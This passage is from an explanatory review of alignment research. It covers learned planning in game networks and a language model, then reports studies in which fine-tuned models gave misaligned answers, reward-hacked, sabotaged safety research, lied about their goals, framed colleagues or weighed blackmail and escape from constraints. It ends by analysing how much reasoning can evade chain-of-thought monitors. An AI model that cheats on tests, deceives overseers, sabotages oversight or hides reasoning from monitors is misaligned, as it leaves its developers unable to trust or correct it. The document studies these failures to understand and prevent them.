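2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these paths by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through them.
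4. The same extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along a failed path and erase its last few squares. An alternative path can then grow from an earlier junction.
5. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.
6. A few further channels pick out the next move from the surviving plan.

Interventions on the network support each of these steps. When the researchers forced the negative numbers at a wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked path and tried to connect its plan through the wall. In a wider test, the same edit prevented the erasure of blocked paths in 85% of cases in the long-range channels and 49% in the short-range ones, where negative numbers also have other uses. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections through which directions suppress each other left both routes active. Four more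 networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

### Whether the Sokoban network has a goal

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had found neither a stored value for each plan nor a mechanism for comparing plans. The 2025 paper found that the network represents competing paths and selects between them, and they now present it as an actual learned optimiser under the 2019 definition. They regard the strength of a path's activations as a learned measure of its value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network selects the path with the strongest activations.

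That value differs from the training reward. The penalty for each step should favour short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. Short routes usually win because they connect to the target first. The researchers showed this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's activations, each two squares short of the target. One had a total length of 13 squares and the other 7. The network took the longer one. When the longer path was three squares short instead, the network took the shorter one. In normal play, taking the first route that connects leads to much the same behaviour as preferring short routes, so only an inspection of the mechanism could distinguish them.

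Whether this meets the definition depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The network clearly represents and compares options, but the goal of getting boxes onto targets is spread across many kernels that respond to target squares in the right way, with no separate representation. When experiments redirected the plan, the route changed but the boxes still went to targets. The explanation is also incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning and the researchers can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

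The method benefited from the network's unusual layout. Each activation corresponds to a square of the board, so a plan appears in the activations as a row of arrows.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally pairs its network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The network is trained to match the results of that search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program, as it processes a position once and rates every legal move. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

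"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the network in Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, to avoid positions where simple rules suffice. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should influence its choice of the first.

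The main technique was activation patching. The researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. A large change in the output means that the square held information the network needed. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would end had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares was equivalent to cutting it from 50% to only about 37%.

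They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention value in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the probability the network gave the correct move by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

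This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

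Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layer replaced it with another. Some of the replaced moves began a forced checkmate. The look-ahead was working in these positions, since the patching, attention and probe results looked much the same as in solved ones.

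In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer favoured and found that the late layers shifted towards caution. They then changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved.

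When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten positions, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so a badly chosen training objective did not cause the errors. The network probably learned to prefer safe moves, which works well in ordinary games but overrides its own calculation in rare positions. An inspector who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move in every one of these puzzles.

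### A maze network with a movable target

The Sokoban and chess studies found clearer evidence of planning than of a goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. Like the agent in the maze with red doors, it could earn the same reward by pursuing different goals. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

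Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes parted predicted whether the network went to the cheese or the corner in 82% of mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been right in 71%. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even if the walk to it was no shorter. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one takes effect. Shard theory, which Turner also worked on, would predict this.

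About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high values at the location of the cheese. The researchers changed one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in one of these channels, to a large positive value. The network then often headed for the location that corresponded to the edited activation instead of the real cheese. The edit was similar to changing the destination in a route finder.

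But the control was only partial. It was hard to steer the network to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner, and the edit sometimes failed to draw it to the chosen square, just as real cheese sometimes did. In small mazes without cheese, Mini and colleagues measured the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. It was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Placing real cheese on the square instead gave a higher average, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. An inspector who had found only the eleven channels would have missed the network's attraction to the corner and part of its cheese-seeking.

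Mini and colleagues could move the network's goal, but they did not show that the network searches by comparing routes before it moves. It may have learned only which way to step, given a maze and a marked location.

### How a language model plans a rhyme

A language model has no game board on which to look for planned moves. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, using attribution graphs, which map how internal features cause other features and the output on a single prompt.

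To make such a graph, the researchers first train a more readable stand-in for the model's multilayer perceptrons, in this case one with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms for each prompt to make up for the stand-in's errors. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, discard the weak links, and group similar features by hand. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin".

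The graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing the same features in the original. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the original model output "Sacramento".

They used this method to study how the model writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model, although it writes one word at a time, chose its rhyme before starting the second line rather than improvising until the end and then looking for one. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, driven by features for the sound of "grab it".

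These features affected the whole line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing them led the model towards a line ending in "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It sometimes did so even when the word didn't rhyme. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

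The model represents at least two options and works towards one of them. It is less clear how the model evaluates them, because features for a rhyme and a topic could make a word likely without the model comparing finished lines. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some plans, or the model may not have planned every poem. Across the prompts they tried, their graphs gave satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and the published cases come from these successes.

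The plan also lasts for only one line of verse. The model plans a rhyme because it was prompted for a couplet, and the experiment gives no evidence that "rabbit" affects how it writes code or drafts a contract. The game networks are narrower still, because each has only one task. Together these studies make it plausible that a large model could plan internally towards an outcome, but none tested for an objective that persists across domains.

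### Search or stored heuristics

Much of what looks like planning could also come from heuristics, rules of thumb stored in the weights by training. A chess network might attack two pieces at once with a knight because that pattern usually wins, without computing what happens next. With enough such rules, it would make many of the same moves as a player that searches ahead.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add accurately by combining stored rules. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other applies a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number that fits both is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in astronomical tables and in journal citations, where it helped predict a year from a volume number. A stored rule can therefore serve several domains,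 and its wide use is not evidence that the model is pursuing a goal.

One way to tell search from stored rules is to test a network on problems larger than any it trained on. With a new output stage that could handle bigger boards, the Sokoban network solved some levels three to four times the size of its training levels, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It also failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path's activations faded before the path reached the target. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This would be unexpected if the network had only memorised positions, because increasing the weights would strengthen its stored answers without adding new ones.

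People disagree about whether larger models will rely on search. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal argued that search takes too much computation to account for most of what a model can do. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in which plans it generates. The number of layers also limits how many comparison steps it can carry out in one pass. Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess engine that searches very quickly because it uses rules specialised for winning. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use.

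Wentworth replied that a general searcher can produce new rules of thumb when it needs them. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any pair of start and end points. People can also work out how to do many different jobs. The commenter accepted that a learned program could have this structure but expected trained systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

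The Sokoban network lies between these positions. It forms and compares paths, but its preference for short ones is built into the way they grow. The chess network combines look-ahead with habits that can override it. If large models are similar, an inspector can't rely on finding one stored goal. Suppose a model drafts a contract by comparing three clauses and choosing the one that best serves the user, but all three would make the user depend on the model. The goal used in the comparison would look harmless, because the bias lies in the habits that produced the options.

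## How behaviour trained in one domain spreads to others

A biased habit does more damage if it affects a model's work in every field. Training can create such habits by accident, because teaching a model to behave differently on one kind of task often changes its behaviour on others.

### Training on insecure code

In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but did not mention it.

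The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do, and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

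*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two control experiments that show what the effect depends on. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers were word for word the same insecure programs that had produced the effect, but the users had asked for insecure code and given a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. Neither set made the model misaligned. The insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the model has to learn to give it to people who haven't asked for it.

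Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming. They wrote sets of bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training on any of these sets produced broad misalignment, while training on matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. The researchers also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

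The size of the effect varies widely. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the insecure-code training on the open model Olmo-32B, and its average misalignment rate across several tests rose by only about 4%.

### From cheating to sabotage

Developers can unintentionally teach a model to reward hack, which means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task. A model that repairs programs might learn, for example, to end the program before any test can fail. A small share of training examples that show cheating may be enough to teach reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes an environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Models learned to cheat when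 just 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, and the cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported that a model that learns to cheat may also learn other kinds of misbehaviour. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat pervasively. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and lied about its goals. According to Evoke Security (2025), a security company, the model hid its true intentions in 50% of its responses, and 12% of the time it sabotaged code in a way that would make reward hacking harder to detect.

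Ordinary safety training only partly removed the problem. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming, so a reviewer who tested only its conversation would have passed it.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell dramatically. Strict warnings against cheating increased that misalignment, presumably because a model that cheats despite a warning also learns to defy instructions. Inoculation prompting resembles the control in which users asked for insecure code, because in both cases the model learns the same behaviour without learning that it is a betrayal. Anthropic now uses the method when it trains Claude.

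Outside researchers have had mixed results when repeating the study. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that correct solutions would fail. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. With an inoculation prompt, the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

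Golechha and colleagues found that four open models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. Their results on inoculation prompts were unclear, and in two tests the most misaligned models had been trained with these prompts. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Learning to cheat can clearly change a model's behaviour elsewhere, but how much depends on the model and on details of training that nobody has fully identified.

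Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by changing the model's beliefs about reward hacking. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how that behaviour will spread.

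The documents did work when they created an association that the model had lacked. Given documents stating that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, the model gave more answers that judged actions this way once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the association between cheating and general bad conduct that a model probably learns in pretraining.

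### The same direction and the same attention heads

If separately trained models change internally in the same way, their misalignment probably has a common cause. Researchers look for this cause by searching for a direction, which is a pattern in a model's activations that represents a concept or disposition. They can then steer the model by adding or subtracting this pattern, to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

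Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also use the same components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. To find each copy's direction, they took 50 questions, each with a bad and a good answer, and averaged the difference in activations:

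$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(h_i^{\text{bad}} - h_i^{\text{good}}\right)$$

Here h is the average activation over the words of an answer at a given layer. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards v. The same three heads ranked among the top five in all three models. All the top heads came from six layers, which contain 96 heads in total. If each model's top five were picked at random from those 96, all three lists would share even one head only about 1% of the time.

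The heads also affected behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output and had the model answer nine questions 16 times each.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

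The three shared heads were partly interchangeable. Transplanting them from one fine-tuned model into another restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for bad answers.

This is good evidence of a shared mechanism within one small model. But all three copies started from the same weights, which makes them more likely to change in the same places, and nine questions is a small sample. More than half of the medical model's misalignment also remained after the replacement, so other components must contribute.

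When bad behaviour spreads from one domain to others, honesty seems to be only part of what changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. When the researchers steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model, its honesty score rose well above the original's, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20% and 25%. The paper also concludes that the fine-tuning had left the honesty direction intact.

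### Characters learned from text

Wang and colleagues looked for the concepts behind the change in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million entries. They compared the entries' activity before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 that had become more active, and steered the model with each. Ten of these had the strongest control over misalignment.

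The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a model to play such a character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. The reasoning models gave more direct evidence. After training on wrong answers, they sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" or another disreputable role.

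The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while tests showed misalignment only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering with these features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

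In *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), three Anthropic researchers turn such findings into a general account. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In its simplest form, this works like Bayes' rule:

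$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{helper} \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{helper})} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{saboteur})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{helper})}$$

Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being a saboteur and 99% to its being an honest helper, and that a saboteur is 20 times as likely to slip a flaw into a program. One flawed program raises the probability of a saboteur to about 17%, and three raise it to about 99%. If the user asks for the flaw, an honest helper is as likely as a saboteur to supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare the difference between these cases to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

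Their account also covers models that were trained to use archaic bird names and then began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. One answer gave the number of US states as 38. The training is harmless, so a theory concerned only with safety would not predict this result. But the account is flexible, because one can usually think of some character that fits an observed change. It is most convincing where, as with the toxic persona, researchers have found the character in the model's activations and changed the behaviour by steering with it.

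### The loss of earlier training

Fine-tuning may also undo earlier safety training. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the version further trained as an assistant, and the assistant version after fine-tuning on insecure code. The assistant version gave a low probability to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous people. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave it much higher probabilities, which were similar to each other. Giordani argues that the harmful behaviour remained in the model throughout and that fine-tuning brought it back.

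Giordani also calculated how training on the same flawed programs would change the assistant's weights under each of the two kinds of request. The changes were often unrelated or even opposed, so the model was responding to what the request implied as well as to the code. This fits the loss of safety training, but it fits the persona account equally well.

Some results favour the idea of erosion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. This favours erosion because good chemistry answers seem unlikely to suggest a villain, though they might still suggest someone less careful than the Assistant.

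Other results suggest that erosion can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it on bad advice. This version had little safety training to lose, yet it became about as misaligned as the normal one. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. The harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation. A model that had just returned to its earlier state would match it more closely.

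### Why the effect is uneven

Even a badly affected model answers many questions normally. Zhang and colleagues found that whether it does so depends partly on how it represents the question. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training questions and unrelated test questions in similar ways, and the more the two sets of activations had overlapped beforehand, the more similar the shifts were. Trained behaviour probably spreads more readily to domains whose questions the model represents much like the training questions, even when people see no connection between them.

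The study also looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. In most cases, the better a model had learned its training examples, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. Changing the schedule for adjusting the weights during training did not produce a model that had learned the financial advice equally well but was clearly less misaligned. Soligo and colleagues offer a reason in later work. They found that training reaches a general misaligned solution much more easily than a narrow one. Giving bad advice about everything requires a simpler change to the model than giving bad advice only about money.

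### A goal, a character or less restraint

The spread of bad behaviour looks like cross-domain optimisation, but it could have other causes. Suppose a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts work as a purchasing agent. If it has acquired a goal, such as gaining control of computer systems, it should cheat when that serves the goal and buy honestly otherwise. If it has acquired a malicious character, it should act as a malicious person in that job might, even with nothing to gain. If it has only lost restraint, it should go along more readily with a dishonest employer but start few schemes of its own.

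Most of the results from training on insecure code and bad advice are best explained by the model taking on a character. A model with a serious plan to dominate people would gain nothing by announcing it to a user, but a model playing a film villain might well do so. Loss of restraint doesn't explain why the model would volunteer such a plan. The character also varies with the training data, which a single acquired goal would not predict. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

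The Anthropic study has the strongest evidence that models develop goals. In one test, a hacking group offered to free the model from its constraints if it built a secret way into a customer's system. The model declined, but only after weighing the chance to escape its safety rules against the risk of detection. MacDiarmid and colleagues see some support for the worry that such models "may develop reward-related goals and pursue them in other situations". But in one published example, the model reasoned that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, which is a different goal from reward.

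Many of the test scenarios also supply a motive. In one that Golechha and colleagues used, the model is a trading assistant that learns its role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another, it learns that its operators are about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail. A model with the goal of gaining influence for itself should be dangerous in both. One version of Olmo-7B framed the manager 65% of the time but acted against the monitoring system only 4% of the time, and it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. A more capable model might be more consistent, but this small model's behaviour depends too much on the scenario to suggest a single goal.

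A character can nevertheless have much the same effect as a goal. One that enjoys being needed might encourage dependence on the model in every field, without ever comparing plans for achieving it. Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could pursue an aim that none of its characters has. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The switching mechanism would then be selecting for engagement, even if every character is sincere.

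There is some evidence that preferences a model learns as the Assistant also affect what it writes in other roles. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, whereas the pretrained model usually gave each result about half the probability. Marks and colleagues do not think this settles whether the model has aims of its own.

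### Whether skills spread too

A model needs skill as well as inclination to steer events in a new field. Many developers believe that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. On this view, reinforcement learning on mathematics could improve programming or legal analysis if it brings out a habit of checking each step, which all three require. If it teaches only tricks for solving equations, it should help little outside mathematics.

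Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much such training adds. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch when trained on them. There is no obvious reason for a skill learned from scratch to carry over to other fields.

The experiments on misalignment suggest that conduct spreads across domains more easily than technique. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on secure code instead had much the same effect on its general conduct, but by the end had improved its programming more. In a broader set of tests, every kind of misconduct became rarer, although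 some kinds remained more common than they had been originally.

A model can also know a technique without being inclined to use it. Golechha and colleagues trained four models on about 70,000 documents that described three ways to cheat on programming tests. Afterwards, the models mentioned these methods in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from at most 7%, but rarely used them unless the prompt encouraged it. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating habitual in both Olmo models but in neither of the two GPT-OSS models.

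## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

Anyone who read the "bad boy" remarks in the reasoning models' chains of thought could have noticed that something was wrong. But a monitor can read only what a model writes, so its usefulness depends on how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer's attention heads can read results from earlier positions in the text, but only results from lower layers. What the model computes in layer 40 at one token is available to layer 41 at that token and all later ones, but never to layer 5. A chain of unwritten reasoning can therefore continue at the same token or a later one, but it must keep moving up through the layers, and it ends at the last one. A longer text lets the model do more computation in parallel, but hardly lengthens the chain.

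To continue a calculation beyond the last layer, the model has to output a token, which goes back in at the first layer. A calculation that is too long for one pass through the layers must therefore leave its intermediate results in the text, so the model needs its chain of thought for hard enough tasks. This argument doesn't apply to easier tasks, and how hard a task has to be depends on how many steps in a row the model can do without writing anything down.

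### Counting the steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between readable steps. Counting layers gives a rough measure, but it isn't clear what should count as one layer, since an attention layer does more work in sequence than a simple multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead.

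The three Google DeepMind researchers treat a network as a circuit made of gates. A gate either transforms one number or combines two, for example by adding or multiplying them. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so gates that work side by side don't increase it. Adding n numbers requires a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on. Four numbers require a depth of two, and 1,024 require a depth of ten.

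Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ for } f}\;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P)$$

The definition also limits the size of the circuit. Otherwise, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input could count as a shallow version of a complex computation. For a model that writes as it reasons, the researchers cut the paths at every readable step and take the longest stretch that remains.

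Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds the four products (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step), which makes 4.
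- The output multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps), which makes 3.

$$2 + 4 + 3 = 9$$

Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons each would add only two steps, one for each of the longer sums. Widening layers increases the number of steps much less than adding layers does.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Even at the maximum length, the second term is only 340.

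The figures depend on what a single gate may do. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows a gate to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can combine several operations. With that rule and some other ways of reducing the count, it gives a depth of 1,954 for the same 1-billion-weight Gemma. Each of the model's 26 layers accounts for 73 or 79 steps, most of which add up long lists of numbers. A depth figure is therefore useful only for comparison with others calculated by the same rules, and nobody has a way to convert it into an amount of thinking.

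### Designs that bypass the text

The measure is most useful for comparing designs, because some of them remove the bottleneck. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of unwritten reasoning can grow with every token. A model with a latent chain of thought, such as one using Meta's COCONUT method, feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Gemma 3 1B chooses from 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits back to the first layer, while the model's residual stream at one position holds 18,432 bits (1,152 numbers of 16 bits each).

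Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows in each case. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the residual stream, T the number of tokens in the text and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The last column applies the formulas to a model with 50 layers, a width of 4,096, a text of 131,072 tokens and 10,000 latent steps. These values leave out constant factors, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

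| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) | 14.5 million |

Doubling the text's length raises the transformer's figure by 50 and almost doubles the recurrent network's. A model that stores activations in a permanent memory, reads them back later and adds to them has no limit that depends on its layers, width or text length.

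Some designs fall in between. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before each token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Mamba models usually carry a hidden state from token to token, but Sheffield and colleagues count them as only moderately deeper than transformers because a mathematically equivalent calculation can be run in parallel.

Among open models that reason in text, the Redwood researchers found none deeper than 17,000 by their rules, and growth has been slow. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses on each token, so a model that uses sixteen times as many weights is about twice as deep. They combine this with two further estimates. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and the efficient number of weights grows with the square root of compute. Depth should then grow with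 the eighth root of compute:

$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

That is 22% a year, or a doubling every three to four years. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would multiply a model's depth by a thousand at once. However, the trend is based on open models, and outsiders don't know the designs of most leading closed models.

### What counts as a readable step

All of these figures depend on deciding which steps people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone. The other is to ask what training optimised the step for, since a model that learned to imitate human text probably uses words in roughly their human senses.

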